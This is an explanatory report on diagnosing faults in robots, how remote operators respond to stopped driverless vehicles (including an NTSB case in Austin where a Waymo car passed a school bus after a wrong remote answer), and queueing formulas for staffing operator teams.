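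They then examined 121 of the 364 in detail. In 83, the fault lay between parts of the robot's software. Another 18 involved the software and the hardware, and 20 involved the robot and its surroundings. Developers had connected the nodes wrongly in 23 cases, for example by having one node publish under a name that no other node was listening for. Both nodes can then be working as written, with nothing in either log to explain the missing data.

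The effect on the robot was clear in only 86 of the 121 bugs. The most common effect, in 27 cases, was a software crash, which usually starts in one node and can spread to others that depend on it. In two cases the robot ignored tasks without notifying anyone.

Timperley and colleagues likewise found that failures typically span several components. However, 141 of 219 fixes (64%) changed a single file, and more than half involved 12 lines or fewer. An investigator may therefore have to search the whole robot to find a fault that takes minutes to fix.

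They also found that 106 of their 221 bugs had no meaningful effect on the robot as a whole. Of these, 63 appeared while developers were building the software and were easy to spot. The other 43 were hard to detect because the robot seemed to work. These counts are approximate because many reports did not describe the robot's behaviour, so the researchers had to make an educated guess.

Eleven bugs hid or misrepresented the robot's state to the person watching it. Others in the collection would mislead anyone reading the data afterwards. One robot reported its x, y and z coordinates as x, x and x. A misspelt setting name can make ROS use a default value without any warning. Another program left the time off its messages about the robot's joints, so the receiving programs discarded them as out of date.

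*An Empirical Study on Fault Diagnosis in Robotic Systems* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2023) began with 398 bugs to measure how far an investigator can get with logs alone. A company that makes delivery and hotel robots was the source of 263 bugs, and the other 135 came from the ROBUST collection, so the study overlaps with the ROBUST study. Software was at fault in 196 cases, configuration in 96, hardware or its use in 59, and the physical surroundings or the robot's model of them in 47. Faults of different kinds often looked the same to the user.

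The researchers then recreated 23 of these bugs in a food-delivery system with two mobile robots and a robot arm. Five graduate students each tried to diagnose every bug, for a total of 115 attempts of up to three hours each. They started with a description of the failure, the error messages and the logs. Students who got stuck could ask for traces, which follow a request from node to node, and then for trajectories, which show the robot's movement on its map.

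| Evidence | Newly solved | Running total | Share of 115 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs | 28 | 28 | 24% |
| Logs and traces | 49 | 77 | 67% |
| Logs, traces and trajectories | 7 | 84 | 73% |

The remaining 31 attempts failed. The paper's abstract says traces and trajectories improved the success rate by 58.33% and 8.33%, but those figures are their shares of the 84 successes.

Logs were enough when the fault was close to the place where the software detected it. All five students solved a crash caused by an outdated software library, because the error message named the function that the old version lacked. A robot's clumsy movement was much harder to diagnose. Each node's log looked normal, but the traces showed that speed commands were bypassing the node that smooths them. Another robot stopped in front of a door that was wide enough for it, because a setting had made its safety margin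 too large. Three of the students found the cause, and only after they could see the robot on its map.

The students decided when to ask for more data, so some might have solved more failures with logs alone if they had kept trying. The delivery system was also small, and working engineers would probably have done better than students. But the students had a clear description of each failure and three hours to work on it, which is more than most operators get when a robot is blocking a corridor.

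Knowledge of the robot sometimes made up for missing data. One robot stopped on its way to the charger because its set speed was too low to overcome friction under a heavy load. Two students who already knew about this setting found the cause from the logs, while two others needed the traces to find where the speed came from.

Nobody worked out why one robot wobbled as it moved. The file describing its body gave the wrong centre of mass, a common mistake when developers move control software to a robot whose battery, for example, is in a different place. The logs, traces and trajectories contained no obvious anomaly. Two students suspected the right file but did not know which setting in it mattered.

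## Choosing a response while the robot waits

When a robot stops in a corridor or a traffic lane, its operator usually has to act before anyone knows the cause. This often works, as it did with the dropped cans in Tokyo, but the more the operator intervenes, the more damage a wrong guess can do.

### Reaching a safe state without help

How long an operator can take to decide depends on how safely the robot can wait. For driverless vehicles, engineers call a safe waiting state a minimal risk condition, which Wolf, Krauss and colleagues (2025) define in *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* as a stable, stationary state that minimises the risk of a crash. The vehicle should reach it without a person's help, for example by pulling off a motorway, since a lost connection may be the reason it is stopping.

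In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey sent questions about remote staff to seven companies that run driverless vehicles. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) replied for the trucking company Aurora that if nobody answers a truck's request for help, the truck should stay safe by carrying out a manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo, Zoox, Motional and Nuro described similar behaviour after a lost connection.

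These letters describe what the vehicles should do. Wolf and colleagues likewise assume, as they acknowledge, that a vehicle always reaches the safe state. The definition also covers only the risk of a crash, so a delivery robot parked beside an armed police operation may meet it and still be in the way. In Santa Monica, California, a Waymo car braked, hit a pupil on foot and stopped in the traffic lane. The pupil reported minor injuries. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a Waymo agent in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb.

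An operator has roughly seven choices, listed here from the least to the most intrusive:

| Response | What the operator must know | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | Whether the robot is safe where it is, and how often it frees itself | Time, and perhaps a blocked path | The robot stays stuck, or the danger grows |
| Confirm | The answer to one question about the scene | Seconds of attention | The answer is wrong |
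| Advise | The space around the robot and where it can go | Attention for as long as the manoeuvre takes | The route is bad or out of date |
| Restart | What the restart resets, and whether the danger has passed | Downtime, and possibly evidence | The fault returns, or a safety check starts afresh |
| Drive remotely | The surroundings, moment by moment | One person's full attention | The operator hits something |
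| Send someone | The location, the likely repair and any hazards on site | Travel and staff time | The person arrives too late or without the right part |
| Stop the fleet | Whether other robots share the fault, and where they would stop | The whole service | Healthy robots stop in awkward places |

Wolf and colleagues arrange most of these choices in a sequence for a vehicle that has stopped itself. The operator first checks whether the reason for the stop is gone and, if so, lets the vehicle continue. If the vehicle cannot plan a way forward, the operator proposes a manoeuvre or drives. If that fails, the operator switches off the automation and a colleague goes to the vehicle. The sequence is based on published research and discussions among experts, and still needs testing on real roads.

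### Knowing when to wait

Waiting saves the operator work if the robot is about to free itself. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) tested how well people judge whether it will in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, a study from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO. Their 27 participants supervised a simulated robot as it explored four tunnels. Eleven were novices, eleven knew something about robotics or AI but had not used this simulator, and five were experienced. The maps and software came from CSIRO's team in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge.

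Each tunnel had a planned failure, such as a narrow passage where the robot got stuck. The researchers replayed the same recorded run to everyone, so differences in timing came from the participants. A participant could step in once per tunnel by placing a waypoint, a spot on the map for the robot to drive to. The replay then ended, and the researchers simulated what the robot would have done next. They used ten seconds after the robot got stuck as the reference point for stepping in.

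Novices stepped in significantly earlier than intermediate and experienced operators. They reacted to obvious signs, such as a robot standing still near a wall, while experienced operators gave it time to recover. The robot explored significantly more ground with help from the experienced and intermediate groups than it did alone, but not with help from novices, some of whose interventions made things worse. Timing was part of the reason, but experienced operators also pointed the robot away from the trouble, whereas the others sometimes sent it straight into the narrow passage.

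In the third tunnel, the robot did better alone than with human help. It made no serious mistake until near the end, when it went back down a long tunnel it had already explored and ignored a short new one. Only a few participants recognised and corrected this.

Confidence was a poor guide to skill. On a 10-point scale, novices rated their confidence at 7.0, experienced operators at 6.8 and the intermediate group at 4.2. Only 19 of the 27 participants completed these ratings. Most participants preferred a robot that asks for help to one they had to watch for signs of trouble. The results for experienced operators come from five people. Also, real operators can usually correct a bad first attempt.

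### Confirming and advising

In remote assistance, a robot asks for help and a distant person replies with information or advice, while the robot keeps control of its movement. In remote driving, the person steers, accelerates and brakes in real time and is responsible for the driving.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that the company does not rely on remote drivers. Its agents answer specific requests rather than watch cars continuously, and the car can use or reject their answers. In its letter to Markey, Waymo adds that a reply takes seconds on average and that the car resolves the vast majority of its questions before an agent answers. The letter also describes a car that delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter its path.

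Motional's agents either approve a plan that the vehicle proposes or suggest another, such as two lane changes to get around a blocked pick-up area. Like the other six companies, Motional did not disclose how often people step in, but it reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by March 2026. These are shares, so they don't show whether the total number of requests fell.

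### A wrong answer about a school bus

Just before 8 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. Texas law requires approaching drivers to stop and stay stopped. NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes the incident.

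An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then passed the bus. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. There was no crash.

*Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) reports that all seven companies had claimed their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. The office thinks the Austin case casts doubt on this claim. It asks whether the agent held a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information. Neither a missing licence nor a slow connection seems a likely explanation. The agent worked at a US centre, while the Waymo agents who lack US licences work in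 the Philippines. The stop arms were out before the car sent its question and after it received the answer, so a delay of a fraction of a second would not have mattered.

The companies' assurance also covers less than it seems to. Their examples mostly involve physical hazards. A Motional vehicle will not proceed if it detects an object in its path, and a Waymo car should refuse an unsafe route. In Austin, the agent was wrong about a fact the car needed to apply the law. If a car asks because its software cannot answer the question, it has little basis for rejecting the reply. Waymo writes that its cars sometimes ask even when they could proceed confidently, but the Austin car had stopped and moved only after the agent replied.

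The wrong "no" sent the car past children boarding a bus, while a wrong "yes" would only have kept an empty car waiting a little longer. When one mistake is so much worse than the other, a company could require two agents to agree before the car moves, though this would add to the agents' workload.

### Three ways to suggest a route

When the operator's advice is a whole route, the method of entering it makes a large difference. In *Introducing ROADS*, Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025) had 23 people guide simulated cars through motorway road works in three ways. In path planning, the car offered up to three paths and the operator picked one. In waypoint guidance, the operator clicked a series of points and the software joined them. In trajectory guidance, the operator drew the route by dragging the mouse. In all three, the car controlled its own speed and avoided collisions.

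Between one and four cars requested help at once, and the participant had 120 seconds to get all of them through. Each participant tried all 12 combinations of method and number of cars, for a total of 30 requests.

| Average result | Path planning | Waypoints | Trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload, on a 20-point scale (lower is better) | 6.1 | 8.0 | 9.7 |
| Usability, out of 100 | 82.5 | 65.2 | 58.5 |
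| Total deviation from the middle of the lane (lower is better) | 290 | 471 | 570 |
| Minimum inputs per request without zooming out | 3 | 7 | 10 |

The number of inputs probably explains much of the difference. Average workload rose from 5.5 with one car to 9.5 with four. Participants also missed more requests as the number of cars grew, and the rise was sharpest when they had to draw routes for four cars.

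Colley and colleagues' satisfaction scores indicate that people were less satisfied with two requests at once than with one. Two requests scored 0.47 and one scored −0.86, on a scale where lower is better. The paper also reports, however, that people were most satisfied with two requests, which contradicts these scores.

Path planning was easier in the study than it would be on a real road, because participants always had at least one good path to choose. A real car that asks for help may have no good path to offer, so Colley and colleagues recommend path planning as the default, with waypoints as the fallback. The participants had an average age of 24 and no experience of remote control, and the simulation had no transmission delay. One participant asked for a way to reverse the car, though the system already offered one, and an operator under pressure could just as easily forget an option.

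### Restarting

Tesla's letter to Markey lists system reboots among the commands its operators can send, along with short low-speed nudges, door locking and changes of destination. A restart is tempting because it requires no understanding of the fault. It can clear a frozen program, but it can also remove a protection, as it did for the Volvo truck with the tilting trailer. The operator therefore needs to find out whether the robot stopped because of a danger to itself or others, and whether that danger has passed.

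Restarting a robot by cutting its power can also destroy evidence needed to diagnose the fault, such as unsaved log messages. Saving that evidence first keeps the robot out of service a little longer, but without it engineers may be unable to explain the fault once the robot is working again.

### Driving from a distance

Tesla is the only one of the seven companies that told Markey its staff may drive a vehicle remotely. Its letter describes this as a last resort after every other option has failed. An operator can take control only when the car is moving at 2 miles per hour or less, and the car then limits the speed to 10 miles per hour (16 km/h). Before accepting commands, the system checks the connection and the vehicle's condition. Tesla says it allows remote driving so that an operator can move a badly placed car without waiting for emergency services or a Tesla employee to reach it.

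Waymo has a more limited tool for a car stranded in a lane of a high-speed road. A specially trained agent can prompt the car to move onto the shoulder at 2 miles per hour with the steering at fixed angles. As of February 2026, nobody had used the tool outside training.

Electrek (2026) describes three crashes in which a remote operator was driving a Tesla robotaxi. In July 2025, a car would not move forward, so an operator took over, turned left, mounted a kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 miles per hour. In January 2026, another operator drove into a construction barricade at 9 miles per hour. The third crash happened in Houston, and Tesla's report to the government listed a remote driver. The first two cars were travelling below Tesla's speed limit, which can reduce damage but would not have prevented either crash.

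### What delay does to steering and to advice

Latency is the time that information takes to travel between the vehicle and the operator. Markey's office collected one-way figures from the companies:

| Company | Typical one-way latency | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, US centres | 150 ms | Not given |
| Waymo, Philippines | 250 ms | Not given |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not given |
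| Motional | 300 ms from the vehicle, 80 ms to it | Not given |
| Zoox | Not given | 333 ms |
| Aurora, Tesla | Not given | Not given |

A car moving at speed v travels a distance e = v · Δt before a picture delayed by Δt reaches the remote driver. At 10 miles per hour, or about 4.5 metres per second, a delay of 300 milliseconds puts the car 1.3 metres ahead of where the driver sees it. At 60 miles per hour, the gap is 8 metres. The car then travels further while the driver reacts and the command travels back. This is why Colley and colleagues cite earlier work that considers a remote takeover safe only below about 10 miles per hour, or when the vehicle has already pulled over.

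Markey's office cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025), people steering a mobile robot became significantly slower and less accurate as the delay rose from 200 to 300 milliseconds. *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026) found that lane keeping broke down at one-way delays between 150 and 225 milliseconds. But an automatic controller steered in those 180 simulated runs, so the result is not a limit for human drivers.

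A network delay figure can also understate the total delay. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) measured up to 750 milliseconds between the operator's steering command and the vehicle's response, including the time the steering system needed. The team judged the vehicle safe only below 20 km/h. Averages also hide variation, and *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) cites earlier findings that remote driving tolerates a small, steady delay better than a changing one. May Mobility's worst-case delay would therefore matter more than its average if its agents steered the vehicles, but they cannot drive.

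These thresholds do not carry over to advice. Markey's office found no research or federal standard that defines a dangerous latency for remote assistance. A Waymo agent's reply takes seconds, so an extra tenth of a second each way from the Philippines barely changes how old the information is. It matters more whether the scene can change while the agent is thinking. A route around a parked van will probably still be good five seconds later, but a gap in traffic may have closed, and the car has to check for that itself.

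The figures also leave out the wait for a free agent. This wait can be far longer than any transmission delay when many cars request help at once, as Waymo's did during a blackout in San Francisco.

### Sending someone, or stopping the fleet

If remote help fails, a Motional vehicle stays in its minimal risk condition and the company may send nearby staff. A partial diagnosis is more useful at this point than before a remote response, because the technician has to decide what to bring. With an ambiguous code like Universal Robots' C46, a technician who prepares for only one of the two possible repairs may have to make a second trip. The operator also has to know whether staff can safely approach the robot, which they could not do with the delivery robot at the police operation in Arizona.

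Stopping the fleet makes sense when other robots probably share the fault. Coco's deployment error in Chicago, for example, was a reason to hold back any robots that had not yet left. An operator handling one vehicle can't easily tell whether others share its fault. Wolf and colleagues assign a separate fleet manager to watch all the vehicles and their error messages. The decision to stop the fleet is harder when each vehicle fails only occasionally.

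CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports that Waymo cars in Austin had received at least two dozen violations for passing school buses. In November 2025, the school district asked Waymo to halt its cars during the hours when school buses run. Waymo refused and relied on a software update, but its cars committed at least four more violations afterwards.

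Waymo pointed out that none of the incidents had led to a collision and claimed that its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers. It also said that human drivers in the district had illegally passed stopped school buses more than 10,000 times a year. Human drivers far outnumber Waymo cars, so that total does not show which group passes a stopped bus more often per encounter.

The district's request would have required Waymo to suspend part of its service in one city for part of the day. Waymo instead issued a recall in December 2025 to update the software of 3,067 vehicles, and the wrong answer from Michigan came a month later. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the US road-safety regulator opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles in November 2026.

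## Working out how many operators a fleet needs

How many robots one operator can look after depends on two durations. Neglect time is how long a robot works acceptably without human attention. Interaction time is how long a person needs to deal with one robot, including the time to understand its situation. Dealing with a stopped robot may mean answering one question about the scene or driving the robot out of the way.

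### The fan-out formula

Suppose a delivery robot runs for 30 minutes by itself and then needs 2 minutes of help. During those 30 minutes the operator has time to help 15 other robots for 2 minutes each, so one person can keep 16 robots going. In general:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, reach the same result from the share of an operator's attention that one robot requires. A robot that needs 2 minutes of attention in every 32 takes up a sixteenth of the operator's time, so 16 of them take up all of it.

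If the operator has to read raw logs before each response, the interaction time might rise to 8 minutes. The fan-out then falls to 30 ÷ 8 + 1, or 4.75. One person can look after fewer than a third as many robots as before, even though the robots stop no more often.

Making the robots more reliable may reduce the need for operators less than the formula suggests, because automation removes the easiest cases first, as Bainbridge observed, and the remaining cases take longer on average. Suppose half of all requests take 1 minute and the other half take 3, for an average of 2. If a software update eliminates the 1-minute requests, the neglect time doubles to about 60 minutes. The fan-out would be 31 if the interaction time stayed at 2 minutes, but the remaining requests all take 3 minutes, so it is only 21.

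Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, divide interaction time into four parts: choosing which robot to help, catching up on what it was doing, working out a solution and entering the command. In their experience, entering the command takes a minor share of the time when one person oversees several robots. Operators read logs during the second and third parts, so a quicker joystick or menu would save little time for someone who spends six minutes on a log.

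A stopped robot also does no work while the operator diagnoses it. In the first example, the operator looks after 16 robots, but on average only 15 are working. A car, by contrast, moves for as long as the driver attends to it, so its neglect time is close to zero and its fan-out is close to one.

### Waiting and switching

The basic formula assumes that the operator turns to each robot as soon as it needs help. In practice robots wait, because the operator is busy with another one or has not noticed the problem. Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, tested a later version that includes this delay:

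fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each robot waits 2 minutes on average, the fan-out falls from 16 to 8.5 for 2-minute requests and from 4.75 to 4 for 8-minute diagnoses. The correction is crude because it counts waiting time as the operator's work, although the operator spends that time helping another robot.

Neither formula has a separate term for switching time, the time an operator takes to decide which robot to deal with next. Crandall and Cummings used it only as an input to a computer simulation. Olsen and Wood already include it in interaction time, so adding it to their formula counts it twice. Leaving it out is probably the more common mistake, and it happens when timing starts only once the operator opens a robot's log. If choosing the robot takes a minute, a 2-minute request actually takes 3 minutes, and the fan-out is 11 instead of 16.

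### How the formulas did in tests

Olsen and Wood tested their ideas with simulated robots in a maze. Eight people at a time raced to find ten hidden targets. Each person had 18 robots, more than anyone could use, and Olsen and Wood measured fan-out as the average number of robots moving at once. One kind of robot stopped at the first obstacle, another bounced off obstacles, and a third could see a short distance ahead and plan a way round.

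| Average fan-out | Stops at obstacles | Bounces off | Plans ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with 35% obstacles | 1.46 | 2.94 | 5.11 |
| Maze with 22% obstacles | 1.84 | 3.36 | 9.09 |
| 35% obstacles, smaller display with scrolling | 1.12 | 2.47 | 3.97 |

The same robot could have a fan-out of 5 in one maze and 9 in another, so a figure measured at a quiet test site is a poor guide to fan-out on a crowded street.

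Olsen and Wood could not observe how long people spent thinking, so they calculated the effort per robot from their other measurements. Because all three kinds of robot had the same controls, they checked whether the effort was the same for each. It was in the first two conditions, but on the smaller display the simplest robots took more effort than the others. The researchers also saw that people who could barely keep one robot moving spent most of their time on commands and little on planning, so the formula is least reliable when the fan-out is close to one.

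Fan-out can be a misleading goal because it depends on robot speed. When the researchers made the bouncing robots five times faster, fan-out fell from 4.44 to 1.62 because the robots reached the next obstacle sooner. Slowing a robot down therefore raises its fan-out, but the robot may take longer to do its job.

Motivation also affected fan-out. Some students made little effort in early sessions, so the researchers switched to races with cash prizes and measured much higher fan-outs. An operator in the seventh hour of a shift is unlikely to perform as well as someone racing for a prize.

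Crandall and Cummings compared the formulas with what a team could do. Twelve people directed two, four, six or eight simulated robots, which collected objects from a maze. To pick up an object, the participant had to find a city on a map, which stood in for work such as identifying something in a video. After eight minutes the maze blew up and destroyed any robot still inside. The score was the number of objects collected minus the number of robots lost.

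Larger teams collected more objects up to about six robots, after which the total levelled off. Teams of six and eight also lost more robots than teams of two and four. The best size was between four and six, depending on how much a robot was worth compared with an object. As the team grew, participants became worse at choosing the robot that most needed attention.

The basic formula's answer depended on how many robots were used to take the measurements. With two robots, participants had time to spare and kept correcting the robots' routes, so each robot's neglect time was short. With eight, they left the robots alone for longer. Measurements from teams of six or eight robots gave a fan-out in the right range, while smaller teams gave lower answers. The version with waiting time was more consistent but too low, and none of the four methods in the study reliably predicted the best team size.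 A company that puts measurements from a three-robot trial into the formula could therefore underestimate how many robots each operator can handle.

### What the operator believes about the robot

In Crandall and Cummings' smaller teams, operators cut the neglect time short even though the robots could have carried on. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) therefore splits neglect time into how long the robot can work by itself and how long its operator estimates that it can. The robot's ability sets an upper limit on fan-out, and the actual fan-out falls further below that limit as the operator's estimate becomes less accurate. The two most common older models both overestimated fan-out in the study.

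An operator might expect trouble after 10 minutes from a robot that could run for 30, and so check it every 10 minutes. If each check takes 2 minutes, the operator's fan-out is 6 robots instead of 16. An operator who checks too rarely leaves robots idle, so a robot that can run for only 10 minutes stands still for 20 if the operator comes back after 30.

*A Human Multi-Agent Teaming Testbed* (Perkins, Sevil and Johnson, 2025) describes a way to measure the two durations. In a game modelled on an escape room, the player sends robots to fetch keys that open a series of locks. Each time, the player estimates how long the robot will work alone, and the software calculates the true time from the distance and the robot's speed. The player cannot watch the robots continuously, which separates time spent on a robot from time spent glancing at it. A later version adds walls, moving traffic and robots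 that plan their own routes, so the software has to estimate the robot's time as well.

*A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (Perkins, 2025) reports three experiments in which the new model predicted fan-out significantly better than the older ones. *Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025) found the same in a new test with less predictable surroundings. Perkins also tested commands to whole groups of robots, which let one person direct more robots but see and control each one less well.

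The older models overestimate here, whereas Crandall and Cummings often found their estimates too low, possibly because researchers have measured neglect time in different ways. Olsen and Wood first measured it by giving a robot a random goal and timing it until it stopped. This consistently gave times that were too long, because real users stepped in earlier. Crandall and Cummings timed robots that people were directing, so their figures already included the early interventions. A manufacturer's neglect time may also be too long if no operator was present during the measurement.

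All of these experiments used simulated robots, and none required participants to diagnose a fault from logs. They show how attention limits the number of robots one operator can handle, but their fan-outs of four, five or nine are not targets for a real fleet.

### Watching is different from answering

The formulas suit robots that ask for help, rather than robots that an operator has to watch for problems. *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (Bogg and Birrell, 2026) describes a study of the second case at Coventry University in England. Twenty-four people watched videos of driverless cars on a single 50-inch screen, in fleets of three, five, seven and nine, for 15 minutes each. They had to spot any car that was stuck or had stopped driving itself, and hand it over to an imaginary colleague.

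Coventry University's press release *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor at the same time?* (2025) reports that performance was steady when one person monitored five to seven cars and dropped considerably with nine. With only three cars, some participants intervened too often. Responses took 13 seconds on average. The release recommends five cars per person.

In the videos, each car got into a situation designed to prompt an intervention about once every ten minutes, or about 54 times an hour for nine cars. At 13 seconds each, the responses would fill only a fifth of the operator's time, and the basic formula would give a fan-out of about 47. The drop at nine cars shows that the formula fits this kind of work badly. The participants also had to follow all the ordinary stops, at traffic lights and in congestion, to tell which ones needed a response.

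Many interventions were unnecessary, and each would have become a request for somebody else to handle. Just over half of these involved cars picking up or dropping off passengers. The longer a car stood still, the more likely participants were to step in, whether or not it needed help.

The trials lasted 15 minutes, which is too short to test the loss of attention that Bainbridge described after about half an hour. Participants also handed over every problem, whereas someone who had to diagnose the fault would have to stop watching the other cars. Wolf and colleagues avoid this conflict by having the fleet manager do the monitoring, so each remote operator deals with only one vehicle at a time.

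### Sharing requests among a team

When several operators share a fleet's requests, no robot needs its own operator. Colley and colleagues argue that the number of vehicles the operators can handle then depends on how long a vehicle can go without attention and how many missed requests other operators can take over. Staffing a fleet resembles staffing a call centre, and the same mathematics applies.

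If 200 robots each need help once every two hours, the fleet sends 100 requests an hour. At 3 minutes per request, that is 300 minutes of work per hour, enough to keep five operators busy without a break. Engineers call this number the load, a, so here a is 5. The fan-out formula gives nearly the same result. With a neglect time of 120 minutes and an interaction time of 3 minutes, the fan-out is 41 robots per operator, so 200 robots need about five operators.

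Five is too few. Requests do not arrive at even intervals, and a team with no spare time can never catch up after a busy spell. The Erlang C formula, which goes back to work on telephone exchanges in 1917, gives the probability that a request has to wait when m operators are on duty. Goodall (2020), in *Non-Technological Challenges for the Remote Operation of Automated Vehicles*, applies it to driverless cars. It takes three steps:

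1. S = 1 + a + a²/2! + … + a^(m−1)/(m−1)!
2. T = (a^m / m!) × m / (m − a)
3. Probability of waiting = T / (S + T)

With a load of 5 and seven operators, S is 113.1 and T is 54.3, so the probability that a request waits is 54.3 ÷ 167.4, or about 32%. Those that wait do so for an average of 90 seconds, which is the 3-minute service time divided by the two spare operators. Eight operators would cut the share that waits to 17%, and ten to under 4%.

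For large teams, the powers and factorials become unwieldy. An easier method starts with B = 1 and, for each operator n from 1 to m, replaces B with aB ÷ (n + aB). The probability of waiting is then mB ÷ (m − a(1 − B)).

The table applies the formula to a fleet ten times as large and to diagnoses that take 9 minutes. Each row gives the smallest number of operators for which no more than about 32% of requests have to wait.

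| Robots | Minutes per request | Load | Operators on duty | Requests that wait | Average wait for those requests | Robots per operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 32% | 90 seconds | 29 |
| 2,000 | 3 | 50 | 56 | 31% | 30 seconds | 36 |
| 200 | 9 | 15 | 19 | 24% | 135 seconds | 11 |
| 2,000 | 9 | 150 | 160 | 32% | 54 seconds | 13 |

Overseeing the 2,000 robots takes 70 operators in ten separate teams of seven, but only 56 in one shared team. The shared team needs fewer because a request that would have waited at one site can go to an idle operator at another. But its operators spend 89% of their time on requests, compared with 71% in a team of seven, which leaves less spare capacity for unusually busy days.

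Longer diagnoses increase the number of operators needed far more than pooling reduces it. If the 200 robots had seven operators and diagnosis time rose to 9 minutes, the team could complete only about 47 diagnoses an hour. Stopped robots would pile up until 93 were still working, at which point requests would also arrive at about 47 an hour. More than half of the fleet would be stopped, even though the robots were as reliable as before.

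The formula makes three assumptions that a real fleet may not meet. It treats the operators as interchangeable, but if only three of the seven can read a log, only those three can handle the difficult requests. It also assumes a moderate spread of request times. If most requests take one minute and a few take an hour, waits will be longer than the formula predicts. Most importantly, it assumes that robots ask for help independently of each other, but a power cut or a faulty software update can make many robots ask for help at once.

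A company also has to employ more operators than it has on duty at any one time. Goodall assumes 12-hour shifts, with four days on and four days off, so keeping one position staffed around the clock takes four people, and keeping seven staffed takes 28. A reviewer of Goodall's paper pointed out that the work may require shorter shifts and more breaks, which would raise the number.

Whetten, Goodrich and Guo's experiment in *Beyond Robot Fan-Out* suggested that operators who coordinate may have unused capacity, a possible gain that queueing formulas leave out.

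### What the published staffing models assume

Goodall calculated how many remote operators the United States would need if every vehicle drove itself. In the busiest hour, about 25 million would be on the road. Nobody knew how often they would ask for help, so Goodall used the rate at which Waymo's test cars had left automatic mode in 2018, about once in 397 hours. The national total, including staff who are off shift, depended mainly on how long each request took:

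| Minutes per request | Remote operators needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4,074 |
| 5 | 19,072 |
| 10 | 37,538 |

Even the highest figure is less than 1% of the 4.4 million people who then drove for a living in the United States.

Goodall required that the chance of a car needing help when no operator was free be no greater than the chance of a human driver becoming suddenly incapacitated, which he estimated from airline pilots' medical records. For 5-minute requests, making the target ten million times stricter required only 6.3% more operators. The increase is this small only for an enormous pool, where random fluctuations largely cancel out. A fleet of 200 robots needs ten operators instead of seven, or 43% more, to cut the share of requests that wait from 32% to under 4%.

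The weak point in Goodall's estimate is the request rate. A test car leaves automatic mode when it fails or a safety driver takes over, while a car in service may request help whenever its software can't interpret a scene with confidence. *A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (Hickert, Yan and Wu, 2024) cites a report that Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, needed a remote intervention every 2.5 to 5 miles in San Francisco. At the average speed of 22 km/h that Goodall gives for the city's main roads, that is one every 11 to 22 minutes, more than a thousand times Goodall's rate. Goodall calculates that one request per hour, each taking one minute, would raise the national total from 4,074 operators to 1.4 million.

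Hickert and colleagues studied the narrower job of supervising driverless cars as they merge onto a motorway. They used traffic counts from 1 August 2018 to simulate a full day at 1,097 merge points in three Californian counties. A car needed a supervisor only if it could collide with another vehicle within five seconds. In Los Angeles County, with a quarter of all cars driverless, the busiest moment required 32 supervisors, compared with 5,067 if every driverless car had its own.

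Their average was 8.1, a quarter of the peak, so a team large enough for the peak would be idle most of the day. One team for all three counties needed fewer people than three separate teams, and the saving grew as the researchers required higher reliability. The results leave out breaks and the time a supervisor needs between cars.

A merging car cannot wait in a queue, so Hickert and colleagues used a different formula, in which a car that finds no free supervisor goes unsupervised. This formula gives the B in the shortcut above. With a load of 5 and seven supervisors, 12% of cars would merge unsupervised. A delivery robot on a pavement can usually wait, and with the same load and staff, 32% of robots would have to. A company has to decide which case describes its machines before it chooses a formula.

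*Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2020) considers requests that need several people at once. When a car predicts a difficult situation, software simulates several ways it might develop and sends each one to a different operator, so that the car has a set of answers ready. The software can also send the same scenario to several people to catch mistakes. Tasks therefore arrive in batches, which Erlang C does not allow for. Daw and colleagues still found that remote support needed substantially fewer people than putting a safety driver in each car.

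If two agents had to agree before a car passed a school bus, a rule that would have helped in Austin, each such request would need two people. Applying the rule to every request from the 200 robots would double the load from 5 to 10. Waits would be longer than Erlang C predicts for a load of 10, because the two tasks from each request always arrive together.

### Waymo's ratio

Perkins and colleagues describe the usual practice as at least one person per robot, but the source they cite dates from 2005. Waymo, by contrast, had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 robotaxis, or about 43 cars per agent. The 70 included the team that deals with collisions and emergency services.

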